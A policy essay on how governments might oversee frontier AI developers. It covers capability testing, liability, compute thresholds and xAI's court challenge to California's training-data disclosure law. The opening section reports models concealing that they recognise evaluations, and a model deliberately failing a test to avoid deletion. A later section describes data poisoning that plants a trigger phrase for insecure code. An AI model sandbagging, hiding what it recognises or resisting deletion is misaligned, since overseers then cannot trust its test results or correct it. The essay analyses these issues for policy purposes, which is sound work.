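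A model can consider that it might be under test without being convinced of it, and neither has to affect its score. Still, a model's written reasoning can understate what it recognises. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. It also recounts a case in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. That case shows that sandbagging can happen, but how often it happens in government tests is much less certain. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate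 of the direction or size of the effect that awareness has on the model's behaviour.

Defenders of testing can answer that a model's success still counts if the model knew it was being tested. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network three times, and it could do so whether or not it believed the network was real. Testers can also make simulations more realistic, compare a model's behaviour before and after release, and read the reasoning it writes as it works. This last check is losing some of its value. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. For example, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

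This answer is good but covers only half of what a regulator might want from a test. A law could forbid the release of any model that completes a certain attack, and officials could enforce it by testing from outside, since a successful attack is hard to explain away. If the law instead required proof that a model could not complete the attack, as drug law requires proof of safety, officials would have to rely on failed attempts. But a model could also fail because testers tried too few times or had too small a budget, or because it performed below its ability. Capability tests are therefore much better grounds for stopping a release than for permitting one. To permit one with confidence, a regulator would want other evidence, which training records or access to the model's internals might provide.

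### Liability for harm

Governments could also wait until a model causes harm and then make the responsible company pay. Under the ordinary law of negligence, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied this idea to frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that developers would have had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose breach of that duty led to such a harm.

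Liability appeals to people who doubt that officials can write good technical rules. The developer, not a court, decides in advance which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them, and it has a reason to decide well because it will have to pay for its mistakes.

But liability applies only after the harm, and no payment makes up for mass deaths. A developer may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Even for smaller harms, the victim needs evidence from the developer's records, such as usage logs and internal test results. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to find out that they used a model, identify which one, and show that its developer had neglected a reasonable precaution.

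By denying victims evidence, secrecy also weakens a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a precaution costs 5 million dollars and lowers the chance of a billion-dollar harm by one percentage point. It prevents 10 million dollars of expected harm, so it is worth taking. If victims could always prove their case, the developer would take the precaution, because its expected payments would fall by the same 10 million. If they can prove their case only one time in five, its expected payments fall by just 2 million, and it would do better financially to skip the precaution.

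Supporters can reply that lawsuits have an advantage over voluntary disclosure, since courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. American litigation in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of their files. However, that release came some four decades after the first studies of smoking and lung cancer. The example also shows that liability worked through compelled disclosure.

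Ball has also proposed a way to combine liability with standards that apply before any harm occurs. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post on the proposal, describes a market of private standards bodies licensed by the federal government. A developer that voluntarily joined one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The threat of liability would give developers a reason to join. Whoever checked compliance would still need to see what the developer was doing, so the scheme would mainly change who receives the information.

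### Thresholds of training compute

A government that wants to act before harm occurs must often decide which models to cover before anyone knows what they can do. Belfield considers it more direct to base scrutiny on capabilities and risks, but notes that people often learn of a model's capabilities only after training or even release. Many governments have therefore used a stand-in, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

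The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and imposes extra duties on its provider, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that industry and government have mostly agreed on the need for a distinct category of the most advanced systems, under various names.

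There are two common ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations used in training, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer multiplies by every weight and adds the result, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Training GPT-3 took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹ weights) × (3 × 10¹¹ tokens), or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

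The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. LaMDA trained on 1,024 chips for 58 days, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²³ operations if each chip performed 70 trillion useful operations per second. Outsiders usually have to assume the rate per chip, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and only the developer knows how much.

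Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. This is an outsider's estimate, since OpenAI withheld the figure. A compute threshold therefore also depends on disclosure, but only of a single number, which a developer could report to a regulator in confidence.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports such thresholds by arguing that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. Compute is also fairly easy to define and measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Belfield explicitly assumes that performance will keep rising reliably as developers use more compute and data, and he accepts that his proposals would lose much of their point if it did not.

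The chief objection is that compute tracks capability only loosely, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the link is getting weaker. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such models do better when they have more time to think about each question, which training compute does not measure. AISI's tests support this, since the model whose limit on cyber tasks rose from 40 minutes to four hours had the same weights throughout. Caputo (2025) similarly warns that rules based on the growth of pre-training will work less well as developers move away from it.

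Training compute has also become harder to count. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, pre-training accounted for about 99 per cent of it. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. Lawmakers must decide whether to include the compute that another model used to write synthetic data, or the compute lost when a training run fails and has to restart. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose the definition that keeps them below it. A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year as computation gets cheaper. To prevent this, SB 1047 added a second condition, that the training compute must have cost more than 100 million dollars.

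A threshold can be defended against much of this criticism if it only selects models for closer examination. Under the EU AI Act, a provider can argue that a model above the line does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. Mistakes then cause some unnecessary paperwork or delay. If the number of operations alone decided whether a developer could release a model, mistakes would be far more serious, and its weak link with capability would be a good reason to reject the rule.

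Basing the law's coverage directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid the need for a proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. For now, the public relies heavily on developers to look for such capabilities.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore base a law's coverage on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than an illustrative 1 billion dollars on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology and to be easier for legislators without technical training to follow.

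Ball and Ramakrishnan consider AI developers to be more like banks than drug manufacturers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's conduct can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers likewise keep changing their models and running the systems around them. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview is a good example of such a change.

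Rules for companies can also address dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Two models that are safe separately might be dangerous together if one can act on its own and the other can provide information about biological weapons.

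Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject relying mainly on rules for how AI is used. Users generally cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and such rules can apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a bill the Texas legislature considered in 2025, a business might have needed a written impact assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm would influence who saw it.

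A spending threshold would not cover a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a more expensive one, just as a compute threshold would not have covered o1-mini. One advantage of using spending is that companies already keep accounts, and auditors know how to check them. A law can also combine tests, as SB 53 does with compute and revenue.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the more serious complaint that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan's framework leaves open how strict the requirements should be. To judge whether a company's practices are adequate, though, a supervisor would have to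 examine its security arrangements, test results and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A company-level law of this kind determines which companies must open their records, so it depends on disclosure as much as the proposals it is meant to replace.

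## The view that forced disclosure costs too much

Some opponents of disclosure laws accept that regulators would learn something from them but think the harm outweighs the benefit. They argue that compelled publication destroys trade secrets, violates companies' right to stay silent, and helps imitators and attackers. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models and now goes by SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block AB 2013, the state law that requires public summaries of training data. xAI made the first two arguments and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

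### What a rival could learn

Any developer can download Common Crawl, so the advantage comes from knowing which pages to keep, what other data to buy, how to clean the text and how often to repeat each source. These choices are expensive to get right. With ten sources and only three possible weights for each, there are 59,049 possible mixes, and nobody can afford to train a large model on every one. Developers test a few mixes on small models and judge which will work at full size. A rival that learned the final mix could skip much of that work. Even a partial list of sources might help a rival by revealing an archive it hadn't known to buy.

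xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed in a related Supreme Court case, calls its training process the "secret sauce" behind its models. It argues that developers would have less reason to invent new training methods if competitors could read about them. This is the standard economic case for protecting trade secrets, and it applies well to data selection, which is costly to work out and cheap to copy.

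The value of xAI's own mix is harder to judge because the company offers no figures or examples. It does treat the information as valuable. It makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and keeps its datasets in locations known only to approved staff, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI engineers to obtain secrets. A judge dismissed the lawsuit, and xAI appealed in August 2026, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). If the accusation is true, rivals want such information badly, but they can also get it without a disclosure law.

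IBM has disclosed far more about its training data than California requires, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and both companies have stayed in business. But OpenAI had fewer serious competitors in 2020 than it has now, and a frontier developer that competes mainly on performance could lose more from disclosure than IBM does.

### Publication as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that officials would take a pesticide maker's property if they disclosed data they had explicitly promised to keep confidential. xAI wants courts to go further and treat any compelled publication of a trade secret as a "per se" taking, which the state must pay for regardless of the public benefit. Publishing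 a trade secret permanently destroys its value as a secret, whereas a landowner who loses a strip of land keeps the rest.

Supporters of AB 2013 often compare its summaries to the ingredient list on a food packet. xAI has a good answer in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court let tobacco companies block disclosure of their ingredients, even though governments had long regulated tobacco heavily. A duty to list ingredients is therefore not automatically lawful when the list is a trade secret.

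If the courts reject the per se theory, they will ask mainly whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep its data secret when it invested in that data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law covers models released since January 2022, although the governor signed it only in September 2024. This helps xAI with its early models, whose data it chose before the law existed, but much less with later ones. California replied that xAI should have expected more regulatory scrutiny even though generative AI was new. This reply is weak because it would mean that companies in any new industry lose their secrets before a legislature has acted.

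xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continued. Its motion predicted that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The account of the ruling in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) shows that xAI won one preliminary point. The company had published a limited summary on 30 December and did not want to add to it, and the state would not promise to leave it alone, so xAI faced a real enough threat to bring the case.

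Bernal also accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had not identified one. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes Bernal as complaining of "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company cannot describe a secret in a public complaint and keep it secret, but courts can accept such evidence under seal, and xAI could still provide it later in the case.

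So far, xAI has predicted a loss of trade secrets but not shown one. It said its own December summary revealed none. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", and Sokhansanj observes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general ones without suing. If the attorney general accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that compliance harms it. The state may demand more, however, since the statute does not specify how much detail is enough. xAI also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague, partly because it does not define "dataset". Bernal was unpersuaded, noting that xAI used the word throughout its own complaint.

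Supporters of disclosure who rely on the summaries being general have to argue that the same document can inform the public without helping competitors. This is plausible for some facts. Whether a dataset contains personal information may matter a great deal to a user, but it doesn't tell a rival how to build the model. The argument is much less plausible for the facts that would best explain a model's abilities, such as the exact mix of sources. The AI industry's survival through almost a year of general summaries is therefore poor evidence that detailed ones would be harmless.

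### When a government can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. American courts extend the right to stay silent to companies, and to facts as well as opinions. Yet the law still requires companies to list the fat in food and the side effects of drugs. Courts have allowed such rules largely because commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection than political or artistic speech.

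In *Zauderer* (1985), the leading case, the Supreme Court held that a state could require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly for the information it gives consumers, so advertisers have only a weak right to withhold facts consumers need. The parties in xAI's case disagree about how far this reasoning extends, and so about which of three standards a court should use.

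| Standard | What the state must show | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it | xAI wants this standard |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal applied this standard |
| *Zauderer* test | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure that is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters want this standard |

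xAI argues that commercial speech means only speech proposing a sale, and that *Zauderer* covers only the correction of misleading advertisements. A company that is saying nothing about its training data is doing neither. If the state makes it speak anyway, on topics the state has chosen, strict scrutiny should apply.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, answers that the Supreme Court described commercial speech as "usually" limited to proposing a sale, and that xAI left out that word. The group also cites earlier decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which applied *Zauderer* to disclosures unrelated to deception. It adds that a company's wish to stay silent cannot decide the matter, because no drug company would volunteer a list of dangerous interactions. This seems the better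 reading within the Ninth Circuit, though the Supreme Court could still prefer xAI's.

Bernal took a middle position, relying on *Stolfi*, a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug prices by two votes to one. According to PYMNTS, that law requires drug companies to report on medicines that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price. Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 also gives buyers information about a product, so it probably regulates commercial speech. He thought xAI's claim that no consumer could use facts about training data "strained credulity", as PPC Land puts it. But he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, because the evidence did not yet show whether California had demanded more than it needed, though that possibility was not enough for an injunction.

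xAI's best argument on speech is that the *Stolfi* reasoning has no obvious limit. Shoppers might like to know how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or what goes into Coca-Cola. If helping consumers decide is always a good enough reason, a state could demand almost any business secret. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest put a version of this question to California's lawyer, asking where the state's power to demand information ends.

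In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of controversial content, because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on political questions. xAI compares AB 2013 to that law and suggests that California wants to press developers into removing what the state regards as bias. The suspicion has some basis, since a legislative analysis listed reducing bias among the law's benefits. But as Sokhansanj notes, the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias or what they do about it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds that bias is often a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday data will be wrong about weekends. Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are plain facts about a company's own product. The two closest to opinion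 are how the data serves the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned it.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief in May 2026 called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law served an important interest in transparency.

On 22 July outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. One was the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often defends free speech against governments. Its position, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), is that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products circulate, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The institute's support suggests that people can take the First Amendment seriously without seeing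 compelled disclosure as a threat to it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, argued that xAI had claimed economic devastation without specifying the burden. In September xAI replied that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided a similar dispute about California's climate disclosure laws. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that the judges let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They held that the state probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or their own climate-related financial risks. The supplier and customer figures concerned other people's conduct, and the risk reports called for subjective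 predictions on a politically contested subject.

This mostly helps California, because a developer's choice of training data is part of its own operations. xAI might still use the ruling to resist questions about what outside suppliers did before selling it a dataset. The part about risk reports could matter more for other AI laws, because a developer's estimate of whether its model might help someone cause a catastrophe is also a politically disputed judgement about the future. If courts extend the climate ruling to such estimates, a state might find it easier to compel a list of data sources than an assessment of danger, although the assessment would be more useful for preventing a disaster.

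Three judges heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited the drug-pricing and climate decisions. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and no news of one has appeared since. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a clear win for California would leave the underlying claims undecided. Bernal has paused his own proceedings until the appeal is over.

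The Supreme Court may also intervene. The drug industry has asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the case in which xAI filed its brief on trade secrets and speech. On 22 June the justices asked the federal government for its opinion before deciding whether to hear the case. Morgan (2026) notes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that they do this in only about a dozen of the thousands of cases they receive each term. A ruling for the drug companies could remove the precedent Bernal relied on.

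Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could endanger laws beyond those on training data, including California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose safety information. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage, since legislators could respond by allowing redactions or defining their terms. California could also win this appeal and still find later disclosure laws harder to defend, because, according to Transformer, intermediate scrutiny alone would give companies stronger grounds to sue. Transformer adds that lawsuits could delay disclosure while models become more capable.

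### What imitators and attackers could use

xAI's constitutional claims do not rest on security, but OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4. The concern about imitators is that a full training recipe would help people who have enough chips but little experience. Besides the mix of data, such a recipe would include the filtering code, the order of the training stages, and the tasks and marking schemes used after pre-training. An imitator could use it to avoid expensive failed runs, and could then leave out the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

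Disclosure could also help attackers. Someone who knew which websites a developer collects, and when, could try data poisoning, which means planting text on those sites in the hope that the next model will learn from it. The planted text might, for example, teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Knowing how the developer filters its data would help the attacker write text that gets through. A detailed list of the requests a model has learned to refuse might also show an attacker which harmful requests the developer overlooked.

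All of this requires much more detail than AB 2013's summaries are likely to contain. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a model was trained on public web pages. A list of web addresses with collection dates would be more useful, but it is also what a copyright holder would most want to see. Security is therefore a reason to limit who sees the most detailed records, but a poor reason to withhold general facts.

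Secrecy harms security too. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) describes how researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train one of the first popular image generators, which they could do only because they had access to the dataset. This benefit of openness is documented, while the harms described above are predictions based on how such attacks would work. Those predictions still deserve some weight because nobody can take back a published recipe.

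### Disclosure in confidence

Much of the harm from forced disclosure comes from publishing information rather than from giving it to a regulator. A trade secret stays protected if the regulator keeps it confidential, and rivals and attackers gain nothing from the file unless it leaks. Other laws already limit what is published. Drug companies in Oregon report to a state agency, which can publish their trade secrets only if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no comparable protection, so it is easier to criticize than a better-designed law would be.

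Confidential disclosure does less to answer the free speech objection. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI attacks the Oregon law even though companies there report to an agency first. If California made its disclosures confidential, it would also lose its main defence of AB 2013, that the summaries help consumers choose between products, because consumers would never see them. To justify requiring confidential disclosure, a state would have to rely on another interest, such as public safety or the enforcement of copyright and privacy law, and show that its officials need the information for that purpose.

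## The view that disclosure alone does not hold developers to account

California defends AB 2013 by arguing that the summaries it requires help consumers choose between products. Several scholars who favour strict oversight of AI companies doubt that such documents help much, because a developer can publish everything the law asks for and carry on as before. Holding a developer to account means finding out what it did, judging whether that was acceptable, and having some way to stop or penalise it. Disclosure helps only with the first of these, and not in every case.

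*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Being able to see a system does not guarantee that someone knows how it works or can govern it, though people sometimes assume it does. A person can have a model's weights without understanding them. And novelists who learned that a company had trained a model on their books could do nothing about it if the courts decided that such training was lawful.

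### The record of disclosure laws outside AI

Legislatures have required disclosures for decades, but the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that these disclosures generally failed to improve people's decisions. They based this on a review of empirical studies of loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and other fields. They also found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, covering businesses from pawnshops to dog breeders.

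Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure fails because it requires too many people to do their part. Legislators must choose the right facts and describe the duty clearly. The company must interpret the duty, gather the information and present it honestly. The reader must then notice the disclosure, understand it and work out what it means for the decision at hand. In their view, people so rarely do all of this that failure is inherent in the technique. They also warn that disclosure laws can drive out better regulation.

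This argument is about standard, pre-packaged information given to people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a first mortgage. California's defence of AB 2013 as a way to inform consumers fits that description closely. A confidential file for an official who reads such files regularly is different, because the official has training, time and perhaps the power to act. The official can still receive irrelevant or false information.

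### Five levels of data disclosure

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten Stanford researchers, including two who work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, apply this kind of criticism to training data. They identify three gaps in disclosure laws. The specification gap is between a law's aims and the facts it requires developers to disclose. The enforcement gap is between the legal duty to disclose and anyone's ability to enforce it. The impact gap is between disclosure and any change in what developers do.

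To measure the specification gap, they sort data disclosures into five levels and work out the lowest level that would serve each aim.

| Level | What the developer provides | An aim it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data: size, sources, processing, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material | Choosing a product whose developer did not use personal data |
| 1b | A description of the supply chain: collection, consent, licences, vendors and workers | Choosing a product whose developer paid its data workers fairly |
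| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about whether a given document is in the data | Finding out whether a developer used a particular book |
| 2b | Samples or other parts of the data | Judging whether the data represents a population |
| 2c | The full dataset | Judging the same thing without relying on a sample |

AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require public descriptions, at levels 1a and 1b. If true, these are enough for some purposes but cannot be enough for others. An auditor who wants to know how well the training data represents speakers of different languages needs to see some of it, because no description written by the developer gives the same assurance. With a random sample of 1,000 documents, the auditor could estimate any language's share to within about three percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level.

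More access is not always better, however. A regulator with the full dataset could answer any question about its contents, but would need contracts and payroll records to learn whether the people in it had consented and what the workers who labelled it had earned. A representative dataset is also neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can correct for an unrepresentative dataset by giving some examples more weight during training. A law meant to prevent biased decisions would therefore work better if it required tests of those decisions.

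The history of AB 2013 helps explain the mismatch. One legislative committee wanted Californians to make informed purchases, while another hoped to reduce bias, false outputs, and privacy and copyright problems. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to assess workers. Industry groups complained about trade secrets and vague terms, and legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", accepted general ranges in place of exact counts, and exempted some systems. Legislators therefore required less disclosure from developers while expecting it to serve more purposes.

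Researchers also have not agreed on the purpose of good documentation. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviews 59 academic contributions on tools for documenting datasets. The tools' creators often cited transparency and accountability as motives but pursued them in radically different ways. They tended to base the tools on their own needs and make them too general. Legislators would have had trouble finding a ready-made form to copy.

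### An author looking for a book

An author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her novel. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose whether its datasets include any material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain. Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, so almost any large collection of web text includes protected material. The developer would give the same answer whether or not it had used her novel, so she learns nothing about her own case.

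She needs level 2a, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. She would submit the title or the text, and the developer would search its data and answer yes or no. No current law requires this.

Even a yes-or-no answer depends on what counts as a match. The simplest search looks for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, that appear in both the novel and the training data. It might find a match when the developer never had the book, because a reviewer quoted a long passage, and it might miss a translation, a paraphrase or a badly scanned copy. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models reproduced text even though the training data contained none of its original n-grams, apparently by stitching fragments together. A developer could use the narrowest definition to truthfully answer no. A law would therefore have to define a match as well as grant the right to ask.

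The author would also have to trust the developer's search, because only someone with access to the data could check it. She could question the model herself, but a model can learn from a book without reproducing any of it on request. A sample at level 2b would hardly help. If the developer released a random 1 per cent of its documents, a novel stored as a single document would have only a 1 per cent chance of being included. Level 2c would let her search the data herself, but it would also expose people's personal information and the developer's trade secrets.

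Authors have obtained one lookup of this kind, through a lawsuit. According to the Authors Guild's *Is Your Book in the Anthropic Settlement Works List?*, a searchable list of books accompanies the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which a court preliminarily approved in September 2025. The list is meant to identify who can claim money, and the Guild says it includes only books with a standard identifying number whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines. Authors who do not find their books there cannot conclude that Anthropic never had them. The list also covers books that Anthropic downloaded, and does not show which ones it used in training.

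Still, the list shows that a lookup by title is practical, at least for books. It also suggests why Shen and colleagues call disclosure necessary but insufficient for protecting copyright. Writers on the list will receive money because they had a legal claim. If courts treat training on books as fair use, other writers could get confirmation that a developer used their work but receive no payment.

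### What happened with nutrition labels

Advocates of data disclosure often call for "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues examined how well nutrition labels on food work in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most food labels. They report that in random samples in 1994 the FDA found 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that it later stopped random sampling.

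The original figures are less alarming. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the tests in a 2008 report. The FDA picked 300 products at random and found 87 per cent of the nutrient values within the range the rules allow. Vitamins A and C did worst, each out of range in 48 per cent of samples. When the FDA repeated the tests in 1996, 91 per cent of values were within range. The failure rate for vitamin C had fallen to 12 per cent, though vitamin A had barely improved. More worryingly, the FDA had done no random sampling in the decade or so since, so nobody knew whether most values were still within range.

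Shen and colleagues also note that the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels in ten years. GAO's figures are again more complete, and include 21 court-ordered seizures over the same period and 463 warning letters in six years. But the share of American food firms under the FDA's jurisdiction that it inspected each year fell from 29 to 22 per cent between 2001 and 2007. The number of firms grew from 51,000 to 65,500, while the number inspected each year stayed at around 15,000, apart from a brief rise in the middle of the period.

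Checking AI developers' disclosures is harder than checking food labels in one way and easier in another. An inspector can buy a packet of biscuits and have a laboratory measure the fat, but nobody can measure a model's training data by buying access to the model. However, there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a regulator with a small expert staff could examine each of them every year. It should not face the problem of numbers that the FDA could not overcome. Finding the experts may be harder, as Shen and colleagues say, because government agencies employ few people who understand AI.

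AB 2013 does not provide for such a staff. It names no agency to enforce it, so the job will probably fall to the attorney general under California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. EU fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. California would have to prove 120,000 violations to collect as much, and it is unclear how many violations one inadequate web page would count as.

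Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the enforcement gap. An author suing under the same Californian law would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing a loss from the copying itself. She could win only a court order or the return of what she had lost. The developer may well prefer to disclose too little, since a copyright claim could cost it far more. In food law, competitors sometimes challenge misleading labels. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice maker POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over the label of a pomegranate drink. AI companies could in principle challenge each other's summaries too, but most have similar data practices to hide.

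### Sesame and trans fat

A disclosure law can also do harm even when every company complies with it. From January 2023, American food companies had to label sesame as an allergen, and companies that did not list it as an ingredient had to keep it away from their products. Bakeries found this very difficult. *New label law has unintended effect* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reports that many manufacturers found it simpler and cheaper to add sesame to the food and list it on the label. Olive Garden added a little sesame flour to its breadsticks, and Wendy's and Chick-fil-A added sesame to their buns. This left the more than 1.6 million Americans who are allergic to sesame with fewer foods they could eat.

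The FDA said it did not support the practice, but in July 2023 it rejected a petition to stop it, according to Healio's *Advocacy groups disappointed in FDA sesame allergen decision* (2023). Adding sesame was still legal in September 2025, when the patient group Allergy & Asthma Network revised its page *Sesame Allergy and Food Labels*.

Shen and colleagues treat the sesame case as over-reporting, since a company risks little by declaring an ingredient too often. The case was worse than that, because companies added sesame to their food to make the labels true. Similarly, an AI developer could declare that its training data may include personal and copyrighted material, and then have no further reason to remove any. If every competitor does the same, customers who object have no alternative.

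Other labels have worked much better. When trans fat, an artificial fat that damages the heart, had to appear on American labels from January 2006, manufacturers substantially reformulated their products to reduce or remove it, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. Different incentives probably explain this. Any shopper might prefer less trans fat, and companies could replace it. Only about one American in 200 is allergic to sesame, so a bakery that added it lost few customers and saved a great deal on cleaning.

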